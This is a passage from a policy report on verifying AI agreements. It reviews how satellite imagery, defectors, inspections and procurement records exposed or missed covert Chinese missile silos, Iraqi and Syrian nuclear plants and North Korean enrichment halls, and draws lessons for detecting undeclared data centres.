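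Researchers found the next two fields within weeks. On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021) gives it 110 silos, and the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* (2021) puts its area at about 800 square kilometres. In August the China Aerospace Studies Institute (2021), part of the US Air Force's university, described a third field near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia, with at least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes. The institute recognised the spacing, the digging and the domes in free Sentinel-2 images, in which a dome covers only about 40 pixels.

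By late 2021 the total had reached about 300 silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021). Builders had by then removed more than 40 shelters, revealing what appeared to be silo lids. Sharper images showed that some other sites with a similar but tighter grid were wind farms. The US Defense Department later reported that China had probably finished the three fields in 2022, and in December 2025 it estimated that more than 100 of the silos held missiles.

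Workers dug most of the shafts and installed the silo parts under the domes, so outsiders could not measure the parts or watch them go in. A radar satellite image of one dome at Yumen, taken in July 2021, clearly showed the frame of the vehicle airlock but only vague outlines in the middle. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was building more silos than missiles and would move the missiles among them, as the United States had once planned to do with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. Eveleth was neutral. If the Defense Department's figure is right, about a third of the silos hold missiles, and satellites may not show which ones.

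### Were the shelters camouflage?

There is a good case that the domes were simply building equipment. Winter temperatures near Jilantai fall below −25 °C, which can freeze and crack fresh concrete, and desert sandstorms are common. The domes resemble those over indoor tennis courts, and builders can put one up in a couple of days. A planner trying to hide a silo field from satellites would be unlikely to mark every silo with a bright object of standard size.

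The Federation of American Scientists says the climate was an important reason for the domes but thinks the builders also wanted to hide technical details, which is the most likely explanation. The builders used domes even in summer, when cold was not a problem. They removed them once the silo was in place and did the less sensitive work in the open. Chinese crews had also used camouflage nets and plain covers over silos in the 1970s and 1980s. The domes protected the concrete and hid the shaft, but they do not seem to have been meant to hide the silo field.

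The United States has also covered missile silos. From 1973, its crews placed prefabricated shelters over Minuteman silos during upgrades. Each shelter covered about 250 square metres, a sixteenth of the area of a Chinese dome. Between four and twelve stood at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. The Soviet Union complained that they broke the 1972 agreement's ban on deliberate concealment. American officials replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but reduced their size by almost half in 1977, which still did not satisfy the Soviet Union. That same year, the United States objected to a large net over a Soviet test silo. The Soviet Union denied that the rule applied but later removed the net.

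The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on why the shelters had been built. In 1979 the United States gave up its shelters, and the SALT II treaty barred any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, whatever its purpose. China was not a party. An agreement on AI could use a similar rule for declared construction sites, so that inspectors would not have to prove why a builder had put up a roof. The rule would help less at undeclared sites, where the owner is already breaking the agreement.

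### Hiding an object and hiding a pattern

A single dome in the desert might have been a sports hall or a grain store. The builders could hide the shaft beneath it, but a hundred domes three kilometres apart, with matching roads and trenches, had few other explanations. Repetition also gives a searcher more chances. If an analyst has a probability *p* of recognising any one site, and the sites are independent, then

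chance of recognising at least one of *n* sites = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent, the chance of recognising at least one site is 2 percent for a single site, 26 percent for 15 and 91 percent for 120. If the sites look alike, recognising one makes the others much easier to find.

The sites are not independent, however, and an analyst who misidentifies one is likely to misidentify others that look the same. The Soviet grain stores had a recognisable appearance, but nobody could identify them until émigrés explained what one was. Analysts could recognise the silos at Yumen because a satellite had photographed one at Jilantai before its shelter went up. Verifiers looking for small data centers would likewise need at least one confirmed example, from an inspection, a defector or a photograph taken before the roof went on. Epoch AI's researchers had such an example in Indiana,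 which let them recognise Amazon's buildings in Mississippi.

Varying the covers would make sites harder to link, but may not be enough to hide the pattern. The Chinese builders used solid sheds, short and long rectangular domes, and round domes, and analysts still connected the fields through their spacing and excavation. Silos are spaced regularly so that one warhead does not destroy two of them, but small data centers linked by fibre have no military need for a grid. Verifiers would therefore have to look for repeated equipment, such as the same model of cooling unit or transformer behind many unrelated buildings.

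## Iraqi and Syrian nuclear plants made to look ordinary

Analysts found China's silo fields by their pattern, but a single building has no such pattern to find. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria after 2001 built secret nuclear plants on open ground, where satellites photographed them, and made them look ordinary. Outsiders learned what the Iraqi plants were only after a war, and they needed photographs taken inside the building to identify the Syrian one.

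### Iraq's separators

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraqi officials later cited the attack as their reason for enriching uranium in secret, according to Physics Today. One of their methods was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then largely dropped the method because others needed much less electricity.

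A separator gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them through a vacuum and bends their path with a magnet. For each atom,

radius of path = √(2 × mass × voltage ÷ charge) ÷ magnetic field.

Uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, differs from the much more common uranium-238 only in mass, so the radii of their paths differ by about 0.6 percent. Iraq's larger machines bent the beam through a half-circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, so the two isotopes landed about 15 millimetres apart, in separate pockets.

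The method is slow. A beam of one ampere carries about 213 grams of uranium a day, of which only 1.5 grams is uranium-235. Inspectors commonly take 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount needed for one bomb. Collecting that much in a year would take 45 amperes running continuously with no losses. One ion source produced only a fraction of an ampere, and much of the uranium missed the collection pockets and coated the inside of the machine. A plant therefore needs large halls and a lot of power to run rows of separators, each with a magnet several metres across and pumps to maintain the vacuum.

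Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, for 90 separators. According to the Federation of American Scientists, eight were working in September 1990, and they produced about half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which contains some 20 grams of uranium-235. Iraq was also building a duplicate plant farther north, at Ash Sharqat, but had not yet installed any separators there.

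### No fence and no power line

Tarmiya lacked the heavy power lines and guarded perimeter that an analyst would have expected at an enrichment plant of this kind. Its electricity came through an underground 30-kilovolt feed from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away, which inspectors discovered only later. The site needed no fence of its own because it lay inside a large military zone. American analysts therefore lacked the clue they had at Krasnoyarsk-26, where the fence showed them that the town was important.

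The substation could supply as much power as the reference facility needs. Carrying 150 megawatts at 30 kilovolts takes a current of about 2,900 amperes, several times what one ordinary cable circuit can carry, so either Iraq laid several cables side by side or Tarmiya was never meant to use the substation's full capacity. Either way, the feed required only ordinary electrical engineering. The substation stood in the open, but far enough from the plant that an analyst studying the plant had no obvious reason to connect the two.

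Iraq also tried to keep chemical traces from escaping. Tarmiya had a multimillion-dollar plant for washing uranium off used separator parts. Its price is one of the few concealment costs on record for the site. The plant filtered its exhaust three times, and the Federation of American Scientists says it was reportedly as clean as any in the West. The filters were useful only against an observer who already suspected enrichment and had come close enough to take samples.

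Iraq was as careful in its purchasing as in its construction. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* attributes much of the program's secrecy to Iraqi buyers ordering parts abroad without telling suppliers what they were for. The program's administrative office gave lectures on how to do this. Many of the parts, such as large pieces of soft iron and electrical power supplies, had ordinary industrial uses, which made cover stories easy to believe.

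Another obstacle was that analysts were watching for centrifuges and reactors, and few thought that any state would choose a method the United States had given up decades earlier. In 1964 American analysts had made the opposite mistake, doubting that the Soviet Union had moved on to a newer method. An image of Tarmiya showed large halls in a military zone, which were common in Iraq.

### Bombs, a defector and a convoy

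Coalition aircraft bombed both plants during the Gulf War in early 1991, although the planners did not know the plants were for enrichment. The American target list had only two nuclear sites when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Inspectors have to say what a large unexplained building is for, whereas a military planner can bomb it on suspicion alone.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear program and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks compliance with nuclear agreements. Iraq left the separators out of its first declarations, and Iraqi crews removed them from Tarmiya before the inspectors came. The first team walked through the bombed halls in May 1991 but could not establish what they had been for, which suggests that even a visit may not reveal a site's purpose once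 the equipment is gone.

Within weeks an Iraqi engineer defected to American forces and described the separators. His account explained puzzling satellite images from that spring, which showed Iraqi crews moving large metal discs. The discs were parts of the separator magnets. By several accounts, a veteran of Oak Ridge also recognised the design from the inspectors' photographs.

The inspectors now knew what to look for. On 23 June they asked to enter an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, where satellites had spotted the equipment. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. On 28 June they reached another military site, near Fallujah, just as dozens of loaded trucks were driving out the back. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the program.

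The satellites had therefore recorded the halls, and later the discs, but it took a person to explain what they were. After that, the satellites were very useful for following the equipment from one barracks to the next. The inspectors still did not know that Iraq had begun a crash program in 1990 to turn highly enriched uranium, already under IAEA monitoring, into a bomb. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, this came out in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the ministry behind the weapons programs, defected. By then, Iraq had spent four years under one of the most intrusive inspection regimes any state has accepted.

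### A box on the Euphrates

Syria began building its reactor in about 2001, in a desert canyon near al-Kibar, east of the Euphrates. The main American account is the transcript of a press briefing by unnamed officials, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials concluded that North Korea had helped build the reactor and that it was the same type as the North Korean plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which uses graphite and is cooled by gas.

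A reactor of this type has a recognisable shape, with a tall central hall and lower sections around it. After finishing the main hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a light false roof that made the building look like a plain box. Much of it was below ground level, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), so it also looked smaller than it was. The canyon hid it from a distance, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. The canyon and the bank guarded against observers on the ground, since a satellite can easily see down into a canyon.

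The water connection took more work. Pipes ran up a canyon from a pump house on the river to an underground tank beside the building. Pumps would have sent the water from there through heat exchangers in the reactor building, and a separate pipe would have returned the warm water to the river downstream of the pump house. The site had no cooling towers. Transformers and high-voltage distribution lines were also underground, and no power lines led out because the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

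The pipes and the pump house were among the last parts finished, in early August 2007, so an analyst studying the site a year or two earlier could have found little sign of a cooling system. After August, the officials saw no more exterior work that the Syrians needed to do before starting the reactor. A verifier who waited for the cooling connection as proof would have had only weeks to act.

The site also had no visible defenses. Anti-aircraft missiles around a lone building in the desert would have drawn attention to it, so their absence is weak evidence of innocence. It also left the building unprotected when Israel bombed it. Several weeks after the bombing, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, told the BBC that the site was an unfinished military building without "any protection, any air defence", as al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026)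 recounts. Assad offered the lack of defenses as evidence of innocence, and some outside sceptics found it persuasive at the time.

### Photographs from inside

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that North Korean nuclear specialists were in contact with senior Syrian officials, and older records suggested that the contacts had begun by 1997. By 2003 the agencies thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria, so they searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the river.

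For a year or more, the officials had an image of the right building but could not identify it. The only high-quality image in the archive showed the building with its exterior already complete. The officials said that nothing about it suggested a reactor, because it lacked a massive electricity supply, large ventilation equipment and, most importantly, visible cooling.

In the spring of 2007 the officials obtained dozens of photographs taken by hand inside and outside the building during construction. They would not say who took the photographs or how they got them. The pictures showed the reactor vessel's steel liner, covered in small cooling pipes. They also showed the pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, which closely matched the one at Yongbyon. Some of the pictures were taken before the false walls were built and showed the building's original outline.

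Analysts had to match the photographs of the reactor to the satellite image because the photographs alone did not prove where the reactor was. They traced a crawlspace in an interior photograph to a wall, then to the windows, and then to a ventilation duct that came out through one of them. The same duct and window appeared in the right place in the satellite image, and the other doors, windows and holes also matched. The analysts needed both sets of images because the satellite image showed where the building was, but only the hand-held photographs showed what it was for.

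The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They believed its plutonium was for weapons, but had low confidence in this because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium and no work on a bomb. Outside analysts had been arguing about the building for months, using commercial images. When news of the photographs broke, one of them wrote a post titled *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), in which "BoE" stood for "Box on the Euphrates".

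### The demolition and the denial

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syrian crews immediately began to clear the site, often at night or under tarpaulins. They removed equipment, blew up the remains on 10 October and covered the ruins with earth by the end of the month. They later put a light metal building on top.

Clearing the site exposed the features that the false walls had hidden. Explosives brought down the light outer structure first and left the heavily reinforced concrete standing, including the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably the pool for used fuel. Two states gave the IAEA images of the ruins, and the agency also bought a radar image. All the images were consistent with a reactor.

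No state had told the IAEA about the site before the attack. The United States made its evidence public in April 2008, about a year after obtaining the photographs, and officials said that earlier disclosure might have pushed Syria into retaliating against Israel. The IAEA formally regretted the delay and the use of force before it could establish the facts. An agency that verifies limits on AI could easily be in the same position. The states with the best intelligence may want to protect a source or keep a military option open, and little may be left to inspect by the time they share what they know.

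Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. It told them that the building had been for missiles and could not have been a reactor, because the area lacked reliable electricity and enough treated water. But the inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running. Syria said that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but Syrian crews had added the connecting pipe only after the bombing, when they also removed parts of the pipe that returned water to the river. The pumps could supply enough water to cool a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, which was more than a missile building could use.

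Samples from the visit contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of industrially processed natural uranium. Syria attributed the uranium to Israeli missiles, which the IAEA judged unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution across the site. Syria then refused further access to the site and three related locations, saying they were military. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is not possible in such work and that inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences.

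The case stalled until Assad lost power in December 2024. Samples that inspectors had taken earlier in 2024 from one of the three related locations also contained processed natural uranium, Shetty (2025) reports. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material. American and Israeli intelligence had been watching one such store, known as Site 99, for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at the site Syria had declared. About 55 tonnes of it was finished fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* (2026). That is roughly one full load for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. Uranium is so dense that the entire stock, cast as one block, would fill less than four cubic metres.

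Excavation at al-Kibar meanwhile uncovered the buried cooling system. On 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported that Syria had been building a reactor there, dropping the "very likely" from its earlier assessment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Eight days later the IAEA's board ended its 2011 finding of non-compliance. The unqualified conclusion came almost nineteen years after the bombing, and a change of government had contributed more to it than any sensor.

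The purpose of the plutonium is still disputed. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program and suggests that the plutonium may have been for North Korea, according to Zappei (2026), in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. The American officials considered and rejected that idea in 2008. The IAEA now links one of the related locations to planned reprocessing, a step missing from the American evidence, but this does not show who would have received the plutonium. Syria had to declare the reactor whatever the plutonium was for.

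### Seen but not recognised

More frequent imaging would have done little in either case. The chance of finding a hidden site is a product of three steps:

chance of detection = chance of imaging it × chance of noticing it, if imaged × chance of recognising it, if noticed.

By 2006, satellites had photographed the building at al-Kibar and analysts had noticed it. The halls at Tarmiya were so large that analysts could hardly have overlooked them. In both cases, analysts had almost no chance of recognizing the site as nuclear until someone with inside knowledge provided information. Satellites are now nearly certain to photograph a building almost anywhere, but more images cannot make up for a low chance of recognizing what the building is for.

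The two sites escaped recognition for different reasons. Syria removed an outline that analysts had seen at Yongbyon and would probably have recognised. Iraq's halls had no outline that analysts associated with enrichment, and few analysts were looking for separators. A verifier can prepare for disguises like Syria's by studying features that are hard to remove, such as the flow of water. Recognising a site like Iraq's takes people who know old and unfashionable methods as well as current ones. For data centers, the older methods might include a cluster of older chips or a cooling design that commercial operators have abandoned.

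Leads mattered as much as expertise. American analysts found the Syrian building only after other intelligence had pointed to one region. Searching all of Syria for possible reactors would have turned up a great many box-shaped buildings.

### What a data center shares with these plants

Tarmiya resembles a data center more closely in its power supply, and al-Kibar in its cooling. A data center of the reference size needs connections for both power and cooling, each with a capacity of 150 megawatts.

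A buried cable can power a data center as well as it powered Tarmiya. A verifier who finds no power line at a suspicious building should look at the substations for several kilometres around and check whether the visible customers account for their capacity. The cable's trench is also visible while it is open, and with near-daily images an analyst can look for it years later, which nobody could do for Tarmiya.

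The reference facility would need a much larger cooling connection than the Syrian reactor. If the water leaves ten degrees warmer than it arrives, removing 25 megawatts of heat takes 0.6 cubic metres of water a second. At a typical speed of two metres a second, that flow fits through a pipe about 60 centimetres wide. The reference facility would need a pipe about one and a half metres wide, or several smaller ones, and a pump house to match. Burying the pipe would hide it, but the intake and the outlet have to be at the water.

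The test that the IAEA applied in 2011 would also work well for data centers. Inspectors measured the capacity of the pumps and cables and asked whether the stated purpose needed that much. A warehouse with cooling for 150 megawatts would fail even if its servers had been removed, though a factory that uses that much power might pass.

Neither plant had to hide its heat for long. With eight of its 90 separators running, Tarmiya would have used about 13 megawatts, if power rises in proportion to the number of machines. Al-Kibar never started. If its reactor had run, the outflow could have warmed a strip of river about three metres wide by one degree, on the same assumptions as for the Yenisei, and no satellite of the time would have detected that. The reference facility would give off six times as much heat from the first week of training. The two cases show that a state can hide a plant's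 connections during construction, but not whether the plant would have stayed hidden in operation.

Computing leaves behind nothing comparable to the uranium particles found at nuclear sites. These particles are a few thousandths of a millimetre across and settle in cracks and soil, and their mix of isotopes shows what a plant has done. After its experience in Iraq, the IAEA made wiping surfaces for them a routine part of inspection. Syria removed or buried a whole building within seven weeks, but inspectors still found particles there. If a state took the servers out of a hall, samples from the room would show copper, dust and perhaps traces of coolant, as samples from many other buildings would.

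Servers are also easier to move than separators. At 100 kilowatts a rack, the reference facility would have at most 1,500 racks, or about a hundred truckloads. Iraq cleared far more awkward equipment out of Abu Ghraib in three days. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would need access within hours, and satellites would need to watch the gates until they arrived. Chips in storage would be even harder to find because they give off no heat. Syria's fuel rods stayed in storage for years, and inspectors reached the rods only when a new government invited them in.

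Purchases are the one kind of evidence that should be stronger for a data center than for a nuclear plant. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration, and the commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The inspectors could not rule out a nuclear purpose, but barite has so many uses that they could not prove one either. AI chips have few uses, so a buyer of a hundred thousand would have trouble claiming they were for something else and would more likely have to hide its identity.

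## North Korea's empty cavern and enrichment halls in ordinary buildings

Analysts saw the nuclear plants that Iraq and Syria built but did not recognise them, whereas in North Korea the United States made nearly the opposite mistake. In 1998 American officials suspected that a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres northwest of the Yongbyon nuclear complex, was for a secret plutonium plant. Inspectors eventually went there and found empty tunnels. North Korea was meanwhile acquiring uranium enrichment technology, which it later used in plain buildings above ground.

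### The price of a visit

The suspicion was serious because of the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium program and the United States supplied fuel oil. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze at five facilities, which did not include Kumchang-ri.

Most of the public details came from South Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* cites reports of a high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard and an excavation of 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. An opposition politician in Seoul took the wiring, a dam and the presence of elite engineers as proof of a nuclear site, but an underground arms factory would also need power, water and guards. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, blamed the alarm on leaks by American intelligence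 officials who wanted to influence policy. He had seen on visits that the country put many kinds of facility underground, and he urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

The United States spent months negotiating access to the site. The first talks, in November 1998, failed after 12 hours. North Korea at first called the site a food store and asked for $300 million for access, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The two governments reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after a fourth round of talks that lasted more than two weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, North Korea agreed to allow a visit in May and further visits later, and the United States agreed to start a project to improve North Korean potato harvests.

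Sources disagree on whether the United States also gave food in exchange for the inspection. American officials insisted that food aid was humanitarian and separate from the talks, and North Korea was suffering a famine. But press reports described a confidential promise of 500,000 tons. NTI counts 600,000 tons after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded.

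### What the inspectors could rule out

A team of 14 Americans spent 20 to 22 May 1999 at the site. According to the State Department in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999), they measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times by routes they chose. They also saw the dams, the substation and the utility buildings above ground. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there.

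The State Department concluded that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like those at Yongbyon and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and still empty in May 2000, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

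It was hard to tell from the empty tunnels what North Korea had intended. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that James Rubin, the U.S. State Department spokesman, acknowledged that the work had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would normally arrive. North Korea may have planned a nuclear plant and dropped the plan when the site became public. When a reporter asked at a State Department briefing what the North Koreans had said the tunnels were for, Rubin replied that the United States cared about facts on the ground rather than explanations.

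North Korea might also have cleared the site before the visit. It had about nine months after the first news reports, and Iraq had emptied a barracks in three days. Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* noted at the time that inspectors might be unable to say anything certain about past activity. The bare rock made a clearance unlikely, because a working plant would have left floors, pipe supports and anchor bolts.

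A similar visit would be less conclusive for a data center. The inspectors could rule out a reactor by measuring the tunnels, but server racks fit into almost any tunnel. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the reference facility needs about 20,000 square metres of floor. With five-metre ceilings, that is 100,000 cubic metres, a quarter of the reported excavation. Inspectors would learn more from the power and water supply, as at al-Kibar. They would also have to return, because a state could fill an empty cavern with servers within months.

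### What the false alarm cost

Suspicion about the empty site at Kumchang-ri put the monitoring of several real nuclear sites at risk, which mattered more than the expense of the food and potatoes. In the autumn of 1998, some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for North Korea's fuel oil, partly because of Kumchang-ri. Congress approved the $35 million only at the last minute, and the president had to certify that North Korea was not conducting nuclear work outside the 1994 deal. Without the oil, North Korea might have ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors at Yongbyon.

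A false alarm can also make the next warning less persuasive. When analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, described a suspected enrichment building 27 years later, they cited Kumchang-ri as a reason not to call a North Korean site nuclear before someone had inspected it. North Korea may also have learned from the affair that it can profit from suspicion. An agreement on AI could avoid much of this by setting the terms of access beforehand, with a set number of short-notice visits and no payment. Inspectors could then check a suspected site without a political crisis, and finding nothing would be routine.

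### A centrifuge hall in an old fuel factory

North Korea's other route to a bomb was the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many into groups called cascades. They measure a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU), and making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 SWU.

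On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to a building at Yongbyon. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, recalls expecting a few small cascades at most. From a control room, the visitors looked down into two long halls filled with centrifuges. Their hosts claimed that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, and made only reactor fuel. That capacity would be enough to produce up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. The visitors could not confirm that the plant was running. On Hecker's six earlier trips, officials had denied having any enrichment program.

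Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disabled workshop for making metal fuel rods, but did not recognise it at first because workers had completely rebuilt the interior. The hosts said the work began in April 2009, the month IAEA inspectors had to leave, and finished a few days before the visit. That is about 19 months, which is fast for a plant of this size, so North Korea had probably practised elsewhere.

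From above, the building had a blue roof about 120 metres long. Analysts watched Yongbyon closely and had already found the site's other new project, a reactor under construction, from its pit of about 40 by 50 metres, but they missed the centrifuges. A new roof on an old factory looks like ordinary maintenance, and the conversion needed no new foundations. Hecker concluded that a second plant elsewhere would be hard to detect, since this one had escaped notice in the middle of a known nuclear site.

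### The building at Kangson

North Korea probably already had a second plant. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported, citing the analyst David Albright, that the country had a secret underground enrichment site with a name like "Kangsong". A later report corrected the name to Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima, near Pyongyang. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute searched satellite images of the area, ruled out other large buildings and settled on a hall about 50 by 110 metres. The hall stood a kilometre from a main road, and an image from 2002 showed no sign of an underground level.

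The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) sets out the evidence. A wall surrounded the site, which had apartment blocks for staff and monuments of the kind that often mark a leader's visit. Large trucks came regularly. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the surrounding roofs but not the hall's, so something inside was giving off heat. An American official confirmed that this was the site intelligence agencies called Kangson. The agencies had noticed the construction in 2007, about six years after it began, but did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010.

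Lewis said only that the building was suitable for enrichment and that nothing obvious contradicted that use. Other analysts had stronger doubts. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location pointed to some other use. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, made a detailed case against enrichment in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020).

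Heinonen thought the building was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts than an enrichment plant. He argued that the windows suggested a heavy upper floor, whereas centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads at ground level. The hall seemed too tall and had no visible air conditioners like those at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's Kahuta plant. States watching the site had reported no deliveries of uranium cylinders, though an enrichment plant of that size should handle 40 to 60 a year. Albright also still saw anomalies, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*. After years of study, experts could not agree on whether the building was an enrichment plant or a workshop that supplied one.

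### What North Korea's photographs settled

North Korea largely ended the argument itself in September 2024, when state media published pictures of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. Analysts at Middlebury and the news service NK Pro matched the pictures to Kangson, where builders had added an annex that spring. A few weeks before the pictures appeared, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) had noted only that the complex shared features with the known plant at Yongbyon. In November the agency's head, Grossi, called Kangson an "undeclared enrichment facility" in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

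The pictures show that Kangson had centrifuges in 2024 but not when the first ones arrived. The Diplomat's account allowed for a start as early as 2003, but Heinonen may have been right that the building was a workshop in 2020, if North Korea converted it later. The start date matters because some estimates of the country's stock of bomb material assume many years of production at Kangson. North Korea published the photographs because it wanted its enemies to know that it could make more bombs, but a state hiding a data center would have little reason to publish photographs of it.

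Analysts recognised the next plant much faster once they had Kangson as an example. According to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), workers began digging foundations for a new building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024. By 9 June 2025, the IAEA had publicly compared it to Kangson. The new hall measures about 120 by 48 metres, and Kangson's main building measures 115 by 52. Satellite images showed a line of pylons, a probable generator building and cooling units. In March 2026, the IAEA judged the power supply and cooling to be similar to Kangson's.

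In June 2026 Kim visited the new hall, and state media again published pictures. *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the IAEA matched them to satellite images taken during construction. The building has room for up to 28 cascades, with centrifuges on both floors. This weakens one of Heinonen's arguments about Kangson, since North Korea was evidently willing to put centrifuges upstairs.

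North Korea has continued to expand its enrichment facilities. The IAEA saw signs that the Kangson annex began operating in January 2026, almost two years after its exterior was finished. In mid-September, workers began another extension to the original Yongbyon hall, and they finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). North Korea may have another enrichment plant at Kusong, but the public evidence for it is weaker.

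Outsiders still have to estimate output from photographs and assumptions. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* puts Kangson's hall at 3,936 centrifuges, each with a capacity of about 4 SWU a year. VERTIC, a British research group on verification, estimates 90,900 SWU a year for the whole country, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Inspectors could check such figures by counting the centrifuges, but none have been in North Korea since 2009.

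### A plant that uses little power

A centrifuge hall is hard to recognise partly because it can look like any other factory and releases almost nothing. The uranium gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak lets air in rather than uranium out. Deliveries are also infrequent, since even Heinonen's estimate of 60 cylinders a year is little more than one a week.

It also uses surprisingly little electricity. A plant's average power follows from its capacity:

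average power (kilowatts) = SWU per year × kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760.

Modern commercial centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The table assumes 100, to allow for older machines and air conditioning.

| Site | Capacity (SWU a year) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon hall, as claimed in 2010 | 8,000 | 0.09 megawatts |
| Kangson hall, Arms Control Wonk's estimate | 15,700 | 0.18 megawatts |
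| All North Korean plants, VERTIC's estimate | 90,900 | 1.0 megawatt |
| Reference facility | none | 150 megawatts |

On these figures, the hall that surprised Hecker used about as much power as a single rack of current Nvidia chips, and all of North Korea's enrichment would use about as much as ten racks. The reference facility needs some 150 times as much power as all of that enrichment. The gap would still be large even if North Korean centrifuges were several times less efficient than assumed.

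The same arithmetic shows why the lack of snow on the roof at Kangson was weak evidence of what the building was used for. Spread over a roof of about 6,000 square metres, 180 kilowatts is 30 watts per square metre, which could melt up to eight centimetres of fresh snow a day if all the heat went into the snow. But a heated workshop with a thin roof would lose about as much heat, so a bare roof was consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Heinonen's.

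AI servers in the same building would need far more cooling. At Koopmanschap and Barten's density, a floor of 6,000 square metres could hold 30 megawatts of computing equipment, about 170 times the estimated power of Kangson's centrifuges. The lack of air conditioners that Heinonen noted was weak evidence against centrifuges, because a few small units could cool them and would be easy to overlook. A verifier who could find no way for 30 megawatts of heat to leave a building would have much better grounds for ruling out a data center of that size.

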